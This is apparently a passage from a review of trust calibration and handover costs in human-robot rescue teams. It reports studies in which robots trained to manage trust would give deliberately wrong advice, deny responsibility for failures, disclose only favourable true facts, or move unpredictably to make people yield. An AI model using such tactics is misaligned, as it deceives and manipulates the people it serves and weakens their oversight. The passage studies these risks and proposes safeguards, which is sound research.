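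The calculation supports the idea that more trust isn't always better, but it also shows how a robot could deceive people for their own good. Chen and colleagues explain that their robot arm couldn't speak, but a robot that can speak should just tell people it will probably drop the glass.

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a reconnaissance mission in which a robot scanned each of 15 sites and advised a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. When the robot was programmed to assume that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it advised, its best policy was to manipulate that person by giving wrong advice and lowering their trust further. When it was programmed to assume that a distrustful person would ignore its advice, its best policy no longer involved this manipulation.

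Rewarding the robot for gaining trust through correct advice mostly removed the problem, except near the end of the mission. But when the robot was accurate and the person began distrustful, this reward increased the team's losses from 768 to 833 points. A designer who judges a robot only by the mission score might not want to use it.

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people with high trust kept it after a failed delivery with a probability of 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility and 0.83 if it gave a detailed explanation. A robot rewarded only for preserving high trust would therefore choose denial. The researchers advise against this when the denial is deceptive or the robot is at fault.

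Banning lies wouldn't be enough. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. For example, a robot could report its 50 successful searches but omit that all of them took place in clear air. Agents can also influence people without words. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes robots that deliberately move unpredictably so that people give way, which risks eroding people's trust in them.

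As with apologies, a robot's message is evidence of its ability only if it would be harder for an incapable robot to produce. A second scan that the crew can check meets this condition. The fire service should also decide in advance which limitations a robot must always report. Webb and Hunt already want the team's plan to specify what the robot communicates and when it must signal uncertainty.

Another safeguard is to tell people what the agent is doing. Guan (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, ran a simulated rescue with 40 participants. The agent explained to half of them how much it trusted them and how this affected its behaviour. Their trust in the agent did not differ significantly from that of the other participants, so the explanations did no obvious harm. But the agent was disclosing its trust in them, and people might react differently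 to an agent that says it is trying to raise their trust in it.

### The cost of a handover

Handing control to a person takes time, and a rescue may have none to spare. The person has to stop what they are doing, understand the situation and take over without causing an accident. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, put these costs into a mathematical model. When the robot is in control and hasn't asked for help, an attempt to take over is worthwhile only if

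expected gain from human control > cost of the attempt / probability that the person takes control.

For example, if an attempt loses the equivalent of 30 seconds and succeeds 75% of the time, human control has to save more than 40 seconds. If a tired operator takes control only 25% of the time, human control has to save more than two minutes. Banik and Hovakimyan applied the model to keeping a drone at a set altitude but have not yet checked the probability against real operators.

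The problem gets worse when one operator supervises several robots. Suppose each of four robots asks for a decision every two minutes, and each decision takes 40 seconds. The operator then has 160 seconds of work every 120 seconds, and the queue grows until the operator ignores a request or approves it without thinking. Explanations help the operator decide, but Verhagen and colleagues point out that reading them also takes time.

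Variable autonomy can therefore work in a crisis only if handovers are rare and the robot has something safe to do while it waits, such as continuing to map. A team can specify both in its plan, but an improvised team that relies on swift trust won't have time to write one, so Webb and Hunt suggest that emergency services could standardise their approach. A firefighter who met an unfamiliar robot an hour after an earthquake would then already know which decisions it would hand back.
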